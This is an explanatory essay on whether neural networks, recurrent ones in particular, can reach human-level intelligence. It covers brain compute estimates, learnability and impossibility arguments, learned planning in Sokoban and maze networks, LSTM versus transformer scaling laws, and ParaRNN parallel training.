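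The study's results are more encouraging about what convolutional networks can represent, since one of moderate size reproduced most of the behavior of a detailed neuron simulation. Such networks can even save computation, and *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses using them as a quicker substitute for the equations in large brain simulations. The four to seven layers are also close to the five layers per firing that a critic of Sutskever's ten-layer argument assumed.

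### Whether one gaming PC would be enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Carlsmith's central figure is too high. He says a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, could probably run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

Byrnes prefers the lower figure of 10^14 synapses, and his estimate of one FLOP per pulse gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. He thinks even this is generous, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly instead of simulating neurons. His example is software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful imitation ran poorly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, but rougher ones that played the same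 games ran well on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes guesses that a similar shortcut for the brain might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number in detail.

Byrnes also estimates that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes and hold 100 times as much vocabulary, celebrity facts and similar knowledge as a person, so a person would need about 1 gigabyte for it. He thinks this kind of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would need about 10 gigabytes. The graphics card can read that much from its memory 100 times per second. Byrnes later discussed raising the estimate to 100 gigabytes, which he thought made little difference, although it would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

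Critics object that graphics cards cannot run a brain-like network at full speed. Such cards reach 10^14 FLOP per second by multiplying large tables of numbers in which every entry contributes to the result. The brain's connections are sparse, meaning that most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them, and few of the existing synapses are active at any moment. One critic calculated that filling the gaps with zeros would turn 10^14 synapses into 10^15 table entries. Updating them all 100 times per second would take 10^17 FLOP per second.

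Fetching data from memory fast enough is also a problem. A card normally fetches a weight once and applies it to many inputs, but a single mind has only one stream of experience. If every FLOP requires a new byte from memory, 10^14 FLOP per second needs 10^14 bytes per second, and the card can deliver only 10^12. The same critic concluded that running one brain-sized network would take about 100 cards. Many copies of an AI could share each fetched weight, but not if each copy kept learning separately, because their weights would then differ.

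Matching the brain may also take far more storage than Byrnes allows. An engineer who works on AI chips assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 one-byte connections each, or 68 terabytes in total. The engineer estimated that 17 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic, but that storing the weights would take about 960, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so the program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

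Byrnes replies that the number of synapses is a poor guide to the amount of information. Unlike a convolutional network, for example, the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field. His critics answer that the brain's large, sparse circuits may save computation because they are not compact. Byrnes doubts this, because GPT-3 seems to achieve more with less computation. GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process and learn from one token, whereas a tenth of the cortex would use ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. That comparison depends on whether GPT-3 achieves as much with a token as a person does with a thought, which is very uncertain.

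If such an AI needed a thousand data-centre chips instead of one graphics card, far fewer people could run it, but leading AI companies could easily afford the $50 million.

### Running, training and evolution

All these figures are for running a finished system. Developers also have to train it, and evolution had to produce a brain capable of learning in the first place. At Carlsmith's central figure, the costs differ enormously:

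| What the computation covers | Calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Running the system for an hour | 10^15 per second × 3,600 seconds | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Training it for about 30 years, as a person learns | 10^15 per second × 10^9 seconds | 10^24 |
| Repeating a billion years of evolution | 10^21 small animals × 10^4 per second each × 3 × 10^16 seconds | 3 × 10^41 |

The last row is only an illustration, because the number of animals and the computation in each are rough guesses.

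The lifetime figure is small by current standards. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A commenter there guesses that the largest Claude models may have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for keeping the totals low, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

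If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals the computation of 100 human lifetimes. At 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's main range, it equals one lifetime, and at 10^21 it equals a ten-thousandth of a lifetime. So companies can already afford a lifetime's worth of computation unless the brain uses much more than most estimates suggest. A recurrent network might need more computation than a transformer to learn the same things (see "Whether performance keeps rising with computing power"), but there is room for some inefficiency.

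Cannell estimated that a human brain performs about 10^25 FLOP in a lifetime. A chip doing 3.6 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second would take almost 90 years to do that much computation at full speed. Allowing for inefficiency, he estimated that it would take less than 1,000 chip-years and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He also proposed that the intelligence of brains and artificial networks depends mainly on how much computation they do while learning, and used this to predict a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

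Cannell's comparisons between animals and software are debatable. He ranked VPT, an OpenAI system that learned to play Minecraft, at around the level of a cat, and at first said it played as well as expert humans. After an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition objected, he narrowed this claim to the ability to craft diamond tools. His rule also applies only to networks with "sufficiently flexible and efficient" designs and learning algorithms, so it assumes that researchers already have a suitable method.

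### Why the operation count does not supply the algorithm

A computer that does 10^15 FLOP per second can run a vast number of programs, very few of them intelligent. The brain estimates suggest that one of those programs would match a person, but they don't show which one. Fugaku was 400 times faster than Carlsmith's central figure, and nobody knew how to program it to think. In 2022, Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than two lifetimes of brain computation by the central estimate, and PaLM did not reach human-level general intelligence. Later models did far better, partly because researchers improved the methods and the data as well as adding computation.

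The lifetime figure also assumes that the network learns as much from each experience as a person does. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a forecast that instead extrapolated from how machine-learning systems learned at the time. Her main estimates for training a brain-sized network ranged from about 10^30 to 10^36 FLOP, at least 10,000 times more than the 2026 runs that Kaplan described. Cannell objected that the same method would have predicted that human-like computer vision was far off, even though convolutional networks had already achieved it in many respects. Both the forecast and the objection depend on how well a learning method uses its data, which can't be determined from the brain's operation count.

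Evolution has already set a newborn brain's layout, its learning rules and what it finds rewarding. Repeating evolution would take about 10^15 times as much computation as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If that were the only way to find equally good starting conditions, no foreseeable computer could do it.

Engineers have better search methods than evolution, though. Evolution tests a design by whether an animal leaves offspring, and an animal's genes don't record what it learned during its life. Gradient descent can adjust every weight after each batch of examples, and researchers can copy a successful network or change one part of it on purpose. The brain's inherited design may also be fairly compact, since the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at two bits each) and only part of it concerns the brain. That limits how much information engineers would have to discover,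 but a short description can still be extremely hard to find.

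## Whether training can find the right network

The fourth premise is that training can find suitable weights with realistic amounts of data and computation. The theorems about representation prove only that such weights exist. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they allege. He found that a surprising number are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something more fundamental.

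A network that can do a task may exist and still be hard to find, much like the combination to a lock. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, and only one opens it. If nothing happens until all four digits are right, a thief may have to try them all, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough. Gradient descent needs similar feedback, because it can improve a network step by step only if small changes in the right direction already reduce the error.

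### Why early inputs are hard to learn from

Recurrent networks can lose this feedback simply because a sequence is long. Suppose a network with a single unit reads the number 1, takes 100 more steps without input, and must then output the number it read. At each step it multiplies its state by a weight w. Setting w = 1 solves the task by keeping the state unchanged, so the network can easily represent a solution.

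To learn w, backpropagation carries the final error back through all 100 steps, and each step multiplies the signal by w. As the first section showed, this shrinks the signal almost to zero if w is 0.9 and magnifies it nearly 14,000-fold if w is 1.1. With that section's step size of 0.05, one step of gradient descent would move w from 0.9 to 0.9003, but from 1.1 to about −1.7 billion. If w started at 0.5, the change would be about 10^-29, so small that rounding would leave w at 0.5 after every step.

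In a realistic network, which has many units and constantly reads new inputs, recent inputs affect the error much more than distant ones, so training mostly adjusts the weights to suit the recent ones. The non-linear function can make the fading worse. The S-shaped function that early networks often used has a slope of at most 0.25, so even with a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten steps. Developers can control signals that grow too large by capping the size of each adjustment, but a cap doesn't restore a signal that has faded.

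An LSTM reduces the problem by giving the signal a better route. Its memory cell follows the rule

c_t = k_t c_(t−1) + a_t g_t

where c_t is the cell's content after step t, k_t is the keep gate, a_t is the add gate and g_t is the new content. An error signal that travels back along the cell is multiplied only by the keep gate at each step. If the gate is 0.99, 37% of the signal survives 100 steps, and if it is 0.999, 90% survives.

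Gated recurrent networks can still lose a signal over many steps. An untrained gate typically outputs about 0.5, so only about 10^-30 of the signal remains after 100 steps. Developers therefore often add a positive constant to the gate's input before training. A constant of 5 raises the output to about 0.993, which preserves about half the signal over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, however, even an output of 0.999 preserves less than 0.005%. Attention connects distant steps directly, so the signal does not have to pass through every step between them.

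### The objection from tree search

A strong error signal may still not lead to the right algorithm. Steven Byrnes, who argued that one gaming PC might be enough for human-level AI, raised this objection in 2020 with the example of Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses this method to build a tree of possible moves and replies, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and explore mainly the promising branches. Byrnes pointed out that engineers programmed this search into AlphaZero, rather than a neural network discovering it during training.

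Byrnes accepted that a recurrent network could emulate tree search, since such networks are Turing complete. But he called it "a big 'if'" whether gradient descent would ever produce one that did. He also guessed that such a network would be perhaps a million times slower than ordinary code. If general intelligence depends on an algorithm like this, people might need to design other components and attach them to the network. Byrnes had very low confidence in the argument from the start, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume he still agreed with it.

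Gwern replied that networks could already do much of what tree search does. For example, the network TreeQN builds and evaluates a small tree internally and learns by gradient descent. Byrnes answered that TreeQN's designers had built in the tree structure themselves, although he softened his claim. Gwern also noted that AlphaZero's network plays well without search because it has learned to predict which moves a search would favour. But another participant cited an experiment with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, on a small Go board. Without tree search, MuZero played worse than a program of strong amateur level, so its network had replaced only part of the search.

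### Networks that learned to plan

The year before Byrnes raised his objection, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published a better test of it. They trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Playing well requires thinking ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level impossible to solve.

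The network was a convolutional LSTM. Its memory was a grid with the same layout as the warehouse, and each square had its own cells and gates. Small filters computed the gates from the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The researchers stacked three of these layers and ran the whole stack three times before each move. They gave the network no search procedure or model of the rules. It learned by trial and error from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels.

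It solved nearly all ordinary levels it had not seen before. It also did better on difficult levels when the researchers made it wait a few steps at the start while its layers kept running. The extra time would be useful to a network that plans, but it would have no obvious use for one that only reacts to familiar patterns.

Later researchers went beyond behaviour and looked inside such networks. In 2024 Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network and found that it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more steps to compute before pushing a box. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues used simple formulas, called probes, to read from the network's state which way it was going to push a box from each square. These plans became more accurate as the network had more time to compute. When the researchers altered the state to contain a different plan, the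 network tended to follow it, which shows that the plan influences its moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out part of the method. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative take over. Gradient descent found this method without anyone programming it. It does a similar job to Monte Carlo tree search but works differently.

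This weakens Byrnes's objection considerably, but only for problems like Sokoban. Training the 2024 version took about two billion moves, which would take a person more than 60 years at one move per second. The network's design also suited the puzzle unusually well. Sokoban takes place on a grid, each move affects only neighbouring squares, and the rules are the same everywhere. Convolutional networks have these assumptions built in. Planning a career or a research project involves no such grid, and the rewards come much later.

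Mazes provide a clearer test of whether a network has learned a method that works beyond its training examples. Avi Schwarzschild, Arpit Bansal and colleagues trained networks that apply the same convolutional block repeatedly. Each repetition spreads information a little further through the maze, so a bigger maze needs only more repetitions. One method that would work this way is to close off every dead end, then the new dead ends that result, until only the route is left.

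Their first networks got worse if they ran for too long. In 2022 the researchers largely fixed this by showing the network the maze again at every repetition and by training it to continue from partly finished solutions. A network trained this way on mazes of 9 by 9 cells could solve mazes of 59 by 59, which have 43 times as many cells. However, Brandon Knutson and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of this kind, though they could solve larger mazes, often failed on mazes with loops, which had been absent from their training. The networks had learned a procedure for one type of maze, and their training had not rewarded a more general one.

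### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Sokoban and mazes have a few fixed rules, and human cognition as a whole may be much harder to learn. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that learning it from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow disproportionately as situations become more complex. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation and that a suitable program exists, but dispute that machine learning can find it.

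They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, encoded as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. She can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no larger than some limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance.

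The required standard is very low. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in a given situation, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

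The theorem is that no method can do this in polynomial time. The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, a source produces strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to work out which is true. The argument then has five steps:

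1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
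5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the learning method cannot exist.

Like most results of this kind, it depends on the unproved but widely believed assumption that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly, even by methods that make random choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that seems human-like but fails in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind in parts would not help. If engineers could quickly train each ability and quickly combine them, they could quickly train the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

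### The reply that the proof covers the wrong problem

According to *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), the weak point is the move from the first step to the second. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings from an arbitrary source. A method could learn very well from people but fail on those strings, so the contradiction would not arise.

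The proof does work if the method must be able to learn from every source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. In that case, though, it only shows that some data that looks learnable can't be learned by any fast method, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The mathematics isn't specific to people. As Guerzhoy points out, one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and the same proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Yet convolutional networks learned to do so successfully in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning the extremely easy task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

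The mistake is to assume that the actual case is as hard as the worst case. Deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of logical conditions is intractable in general, under the usual assumptions, but it is easy if every condition involves at most two values. Showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list. Likewise, a proof about human behaviour would have to use some fact about human behaviour.

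Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A network with a suitable inductive bias can exploit such structure, as convolutional networks do with images. Guerzhoy notes that researchers may never find the right inductive bias for general intelligence, but nobody has proved that they can't.

The theorem's one restriction on the data is that a computer must be able to generate it efficiently, and van Rooij has presented this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy replies that it still allows random gibberish and the output of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. With these sources, a nearly correct guess about how they work gives no better predictions than a wrong one.

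Counting such cases as human behaviour does not seem to repair the proof. People with pen and paper can carry out almost any program, including one that encrypts messages, but if the examples include their written steps, learning becomes much easier. If the examples leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted message, and neither could another person, so failing to predict it would not put a machine below the human level.

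Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, whose main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

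The nearest thing to an answer is the original paper's claim that apparent successes fail under rigorous testing. That may be true of many systems, but it is an empirical claim and does not fix the proof. It also can't explain the brightness example, where a learned program can be right every time.

Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution. If people are the product of a physical process, and producing human-level minds is intractable, then either the complexity assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level minds are impossible to find, but it is weaker evidence about how much computation is needed to find them. Intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows, and evolution had an enormous amount available, about 3 × 10^41 FLOP in the previous section's illustration. Evolution also didn't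 involve learning from recordings of human behaviour, which is the problem the theorem addresses. His reply therefore removes a claimed proof of impossibility but doesn't show that training will succeed, as he acknowledges.

### The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument for impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain, because the brain and its surroundings are complex systems. In their sense, a complex system has many interacting parts, constantly exchanges energy with its environment, and has a changing set of possible states. They are materialists and do not claim that the brain does anything uncomputable.

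They reject the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle as an answer. Even if a computer could simulate any physical system, somebody would first have to supply the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means the state of about 10^26 particles and of everything around the brain that affects it. They also dismiss the universal approximation theorem, because it assumes a fixed function to approximate. And they doubt that a partial model of the brain would be enough, because intoxication and neurological disease badly impair thinking even when only part of the system goes wrong.

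That last point proves little, because a car also stops when one part fails, yet a different engine can still power it. People train a network by looking for weights that produce good answers, not by measuring particles, and the network may work quite differently from a brain. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need an argument against learning itself, and they base it on ergodicity.

A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average over time in one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Coin tossing is ergodic because one person who tosses a coin 10,000 times gets about as many heads as 10,000 people who toss once each. If a process is non-ergodic, the average from one run can be a poor estimate of the average over many runs.

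Their example, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% per round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,150, while a typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and a few huge winners pull up the average.

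Learning theory guarantees that a network will do about as well on new cases as on past examples if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee fails for human life, which is non-ergodic, so the future will not resemble the past examples. They conclude that nobody can ever draw an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

The gamble shows that this does not follow from non-ergodicity alone, because its rules never change. A learner that watched a few hundred rounds could work out both factors and their probabilities, and then calculate the range of outcomes for any player after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are not so simple. They may be right, but then the obstacle is a lack of stable patterns rather than non-ergodicity, and that would need its own evidence. Much of life has stable patterns, including the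 laws of physics, the grammar of a language and the ways people usually react to an insult.

A network can still succeed without a guarantee. The 59-by-59 mazes came from a different distribution than the 9-by-9 ones, and no theorem guaranteed that the network would solve them, but it did. It failed on the mazes with loops. The outcome depends on whether the network has learned something that still holds in the new situation, and researchers have to find that out case by case.

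People face the same difficulty, since each person learns from a single life in a world that never repeats itself exactly, with no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If so, a physical system with limited experience can cope with a non-ergodic world. They would answer that the brain does this without a mathematical model of the world, whereas a computer needs one. But both face the same non-ergodic environment, so that environment cannot explain why only one of them copes. The argument needs some other difference between brains and networks, and calling the brain complex does not identify one.

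Matching human ability also doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular person will do, since people can't do that for one another either. A weather model can produce a year of realistic weather, even though tiny errors in the starting conditions grow too quickly for it to forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon a year from now. Similarly, a network could give sound medical advice or write a good novel without being able to predict what a certain doctor would have advised or what a certain author would have written.

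The argument does identify a weakness in a network whose weights stop changing after training. A person keeps learning as words take on new meanings, laws change and new diseases appear. A recurrent network can adapt somewhat through its state, but it forgets whatever no longer fits there, and continuing to train the weights can overwrite older skills. Schmidhuber's ONE was meant to solve this problem with its recordings of earlier skills.

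Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material, which researchers can test. They attribute many apparent successes to test questions that leaked into the training data (see "Whether such networks can reason about unfamiliar problems").

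## Whether performance keeps rising with computing power

The last premise in the argument from the brain is that performance keeps rising with scale, far enough to reach the human level. Researchers test this by training the same kind of network at several sizes and extrapolating the trend to larger ones. The results for recurrent networks depend heavily on the design. Small, older-style LSTMs fall further behind transformers as computing power grows, but newer recurrent networks have kept up with transformers up to about 7 billion weights.

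### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a well-known version that DeepMind published in 2022:

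L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. DeepMind's values for transformers were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens needs 100 times as much computation, and its loss is 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore halves the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69. Researchers often report perplexity, e^L, which here falls from 13.2 to 8.4. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's predictions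 are as uncertain as a random choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times less computation it needs than an old one to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues used over 200 published language models to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The gain can depend on scale, which a single figure like this doesn't show. If two designs have scaling laws with the same floor and exponents, one always needs the same multiple of the other's computation, but if the exponents differ, the multiple changes as the models grow.

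### Older LSTMs fall further behind

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million on the same kind of web text. They assumed a floor of 1.9 for both and fitted the rest of the loss to the training compute, C:

- **Transformer:** 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- **LSTM:** 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

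The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The researchers estimate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 levels of computation and 352 times at 2023 levels, the latter even for transformers whose developers split computation between weights and data in the inefficient way recommended in 2020.

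If the gap widens like this, an LSTM needs a growing multiple of a transformer's computing power to match it. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If both curves continue, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to reach the same loss, more than 10,000 times as much. Matching a transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^31 FLOP, or 100,000 times as much.

Both curves approach the same floor, so the LSTM would eventually match a given transformer's performance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, a laboratory that had stayed with LSTMs would match GPT-3 almost seven years late and the larger transformer more than eight years late. This supports the claim that LSTMs could succeed in principle, but whether they could in practice depends on how long budgets can keep growing, and they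 would clearly not be the best route.

However, these calculations extend the curves far beyond the experiment, whose largest models used roughly 10^17 FLOP, about a million times less than GPT-3. Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the results a lot. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered, including the switch to transformers, were worth a factor of 3,360 by 2023. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the result ranged from 485 to 35,860.

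The LSTMs were also very simple. The largest had 20.5 million weights, but about 19.3 million of them were in the table that translates tokens into lists of numbers, leaving only 1.2 million for its single recurrent layer. The largest transformer had 16 layers. Gundlach and colleagues tried LSTMs with two layers, but these performed worse than single-layer ones at these sizes. In training, the LSTM's error signal could travel back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could look back up to 128. The researchers acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

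An earlier result suggests one reason for the gap. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers did. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept getting better.

### A modern recurrent network that keeps up

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, using a newer design and far more computation. It analyses 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTM and 292 with transformers. For the same amount of computation, xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers throughout the range tested.

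The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | LSTM with one layer | xLSTM with many layers |
| State of each recurrent layer | A list of up to 384 numbers, updated non-linearly | Tables of numbers, updated linearly |
| Transformer used for comparison | Small model with modern components | Design of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023 |
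| Number of weights | 1.6 million to 29 million | 80 million to 7 billion |
| Largest training compute | About 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Length of training texts | 128 tokens | Mostly 8,192 tokens |
| Lower loss at equal computation | Transformer, by a growing margin | xLSTM |

Despite its name, this version of xLSTM is a linear recurrence, closer to Gated DeltaNet than to the 1997 LSTM. The study therefore shows that linear recurrences can scale well, but not that Gundlach and colleagues were wrong about older LSTMs.

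Text length also matters, because attention takes little computation for texts of 128 tokens but much more for 8,192. Beck and colleagues counted this computation, which many earlier scaling studies had left out. Because xLSTM's recurrent layers need less computation, the same total can train a model with more weights. Among the best models at each level of computation, both designs followed nearly the same line relating size to loss, so xLSTM's advantage seems to come mainly from its larger size. As the researchers increased the text length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best size for a transformer dropped sharply, while the best size for xLSTM changed little.

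A transformer that uses less computation might do better. Many recent ones, including Olmo 3, achieve this by limiting most of their attention layers to the last few thousand tokens. The study also measured only loss, which can hide a recurrent network's weakness at retrieving exact details.

Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, work for NXAI, an Austrian company that develops xLSTM, so they have an interest in the result. But other researchers have found something similar. According to *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues tested other alternatives to standard attention, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and found that they scaled much like transformers.

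### How ParaRNN trains recurrent networks in parallel

Linear recurrences like xLSTM avoid the slow, step-by-step training of older recurrent networks by giving up the non-linear update. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, developed at Apple, that keeps the non-linear update and computes all the network's states in parallel.

Suppose that a network's state is a single number that follows the rule h_t = x_t + 0.1 × h_(t−1)², starting from 0. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1, the states are 1, 1.1 and 1.121. Computing them in order takes three steps, and a text of 2,048 tokens would take 2,048. ParaRNN instead treats the rule at each step as one equation in a large system and solves the whole system by Newton's method, which starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it:

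1. **Guess every state.** Applying the rule as if each previous state were 0 gives 1, 1, 1.
2. **Measure the errors.** Applying the rule to the guesses gives 1, 1.1, 1.1, so the second and third guesses are each 0.1 too low.
3. **Find the slopes.** Near the guesses, a small change in one state changes the next by about 0.2 times as much.
4. **Correct all the states.** Each correction is 0.2 times the previous correction plus the error at that step. The corrections are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.12, and the new guesses are 1, 1.1 and 1.12.
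5. **Repeat.** A second round gives the exact answer, 1, 1.1 and 1.121.

The corrections in the fourth step follow a linear rule, even though the network is non-linear. A chip can therefore calculate them with a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A scan over 2,048 steps takes 11 rounds. In the networks that Danieli and colleagues trained, three repetitions of Newton's method were enough, so the calculation took about 33 parallel rounds instead of 2,048 sequential steps.

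But the total amount of arithmetic is larger. If the state contains 1,000 numbers and each can affect all the others, the slopes at each step form a table with a million entries, and multiplying two such tables takes about a billion multiplications. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by simplifying the LSTM and the GRU so that each memory unit depends only on its own past and the current input, which reduces the slopes at each step to about a thousand entries. Other layers then mix the information from different units.

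With these changes, ParaRNN ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step program. Danieli and colleagues used it to train LSTMs and GRUs of up to 7 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and Mamba-2, a linear recurrence. All models of a given size read the same number of tokens. The table shows their perplexities, where lower is better:

| Weights | Transformer | Simplified LSTM | Simplified GRU | Mamba-2 |
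|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The LSTM and GRU started behind the transformer, caught up at 2.9 billion weights and were ahead at 7 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found the reverse, a widening gap. But these networks had 24 to 32 layers, and their recurrent layers alternated with feedforward layers like the transformer's. They also used short convolutions and gates taken from Mamba. The comparison may also somewhat favor the recurrent networks, because the researchers tried only three learning rates and three settings of another training parameter for each model. At 7 billion weights, each training step took 18% longer for the GRU and 38% longer for the LSTM than for the transformer.

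The results also show that a falling loss can be a poor guide to particular abilities. The transformer's perplexity fell from 17.00 to 9.55 as it grew, but even the 7-billion-weight models scored only 23% to 27% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%.

### When parallel training works

Newton's method needs only a few repetitions if the network is stable, meaning that small differences in its state tend to fade. Gonzalez (2026) proved in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* that in stable networks the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In a chaotic network, where small differences grow, the method converges too slowly to be useful. Danieli and colleagues limited some of their networks' weights to keep the states under control.

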